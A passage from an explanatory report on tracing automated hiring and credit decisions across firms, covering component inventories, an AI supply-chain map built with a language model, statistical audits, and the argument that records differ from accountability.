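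For an AI product, the inventory could include the base model, training datasets and outside services. Software tools can produce much of the list automatically, so it probably takes less work than recording every decision. It is harder to list what those components are themselves built from. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers of digital products to draw up an inventory of their software, but it has to cover only the components they include directly. An investigator would need each supplier's own inventory to trace the rest.

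An inventory also describes a product rather than what happened in a particular case. It might list two recognition services without showing which one identified a given face, and it would not normally include an employer's minimum score. If a supplier replaces a rented model without changing its name, even the list of components can be out of date.

Cobbe and colleagues report that people in the EU have a right to ask an organization who received their personal data. If the organization does not know the recipients' identities, it can name only general categories, such as "analytics providers". A good inventory would make this right more useful by giving the organization names to disclose.

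Some researchers try to find these relationships from outside by mapping supply chains. For a map published in November 2026, Cen and colleagues ran monthly Google searches for news of partnerships, investments and other deals, going back to November 2022. They ran a language model over each page twice to extract pairs of organizations, the type of relationship and the evidence for it. After removing duplicates, unclear entries and organizations that appeared only once or twice, they had a network of 4,520 organizations and 37,472 links.

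The map can reveal indirect dependence. One document showed that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, used OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft. Someone who knew only about the Microsoft contract might not have thought to ask OpenAI for records.

The network is highly concentrated. The best-connected 10 per cent of companies account for about 80 per cent of relationships between companies. The figure is 85.5 per cent for computing and hardware, and 71.1 per cent for data. Concentration has increased since the end of 2023, even as more organizations have joined. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Anthropic are among the network's most central companies.

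Concentration among model providers could make record-keeping easier to improve, because a regulator that persuaded a few large providers to log model versions would affect thousands of products. But the measure of concentration counts publicly reported relationships, not how many decisions pass through each company. The searches also started from large model providers, which makes those companies look more central than they might if the searches had started from hospitals or employers.

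To check the method, the researchers compared 50 randomly chosen relationships with the original pages. Of the 46 they could check, 45 were fully correct and one had the wrong status. They could not check the other four, in some cases because the page no longer existed. The language model therefore seems to describe the documents accurately. However, the check does not measure how many relationships the map misses, and about 80 per cent of the monthly links rest on a single document. The private deals that the map omits probably include many of the ordinary contracts behind hiring and credit software.

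A map like this can be made from public information, without the mapped companies' cooperation. A regulator can use it to decide where to start asking questions, but would still need the companies' records to find out what happened to a particular applicant.

### Testing the whole process

A system-level audit examines the entire process from application to decision, including the human steps. It can detect disparities like the one in the hiring example, where two filters each passed when tested separately but failed when tested together. Auditors can use real results if the companies share them, or submit test applications that differ in only one respect.

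An auditor can test a hiring process without its internal records by submitting test applications, but needs to submit many. Suppose 40 per cent of applicants from one group get through and 32 per cent from another, which is exactly the limit under the American four-fifths rule. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of this size, the auditor needs about 560 applications from each group. If recruiters read them, the audit takes up their time and may delay real applicants. The result also describes the process only at the time of the test, and may no longer hold once someone changes a model or a threshold.

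An audit of this kind cannot show which company caused a difference or explain a particular rejection. Auditors could test for organizational opacity more directly by choosing past decisions at random and trying to reconstruct them, much as food companies practise tracing a contaminated batch. If they reconstructed all 60 decisions in a sample, they could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one decision in 20 could not be reconstructed. The test would reveal missing reference numbers and expired logs before an applicant needed those records. It would be expensive the first time, although much of the expense would come from finding out how poor the existing records were.

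### Can records replace responsibility?

Heilbrunn (2026) argues in *Algorithmic governance and the diffusion of responsibility* that better records may make the underlying problem worse. He distinguishes auditability, the ability to reconstruct a process and check that people followed procedure, from accountability, which requires someone who can justify the decision and answer for its consequences. He argues that organizations are improving auditability while weakening accountability.

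One of his examples is a manager who relies on a dashboard to identify an underperforming employee. When the employee objects, the manager defends the decision by pointing to the indicators. Every figure may be on record, but she has not said whether she thinks the decision was right. In a longer process, software developers, recruiters and compliance officers could each document their own contribution without anyone accepting responsibility for the whole.

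Heilbrunn's essay relies on philosophical argument and invented examples, and gives no evidence that organizations with better records are less willing to accept responsibility. The Robodebt inquiry suggests the opposite, since emails and draft briefs let the commission establish what particular officials had known. Without those documents, officials could more easily have blamed the system as a whole.

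The objection applies more strongly to rules about record-keeping. Suppose the regulator in the three-firm example checks only that each firm has a log. A firm could spend 5 on a log that nobody can join to the others, avoid the penalty and save 35. If all three did this, they would comply with the rule and outsiders would gain nothing. The regulator could prevent this by testing whether investigators can reconstruct decisions from the logs.

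Rules about recording human reasons are easier to evade. A recruiter who must enter a reason whenever she changes the minimum score may choose "operational needs" from a menu every time. A short note in her own words would be more useful, especially if she wrote it before anyone complained, but it could still be incomplete or untrue. Heilbrunn recommends that organizations keep identifiable people with the authority to exercise judgment who answer for the consequences. Here, that would mean naming someone who could question the recruiter's reason and reverse the new minimum. That person would need enough time to read the record, and an estimate based on software and storage costs would leave out that time.
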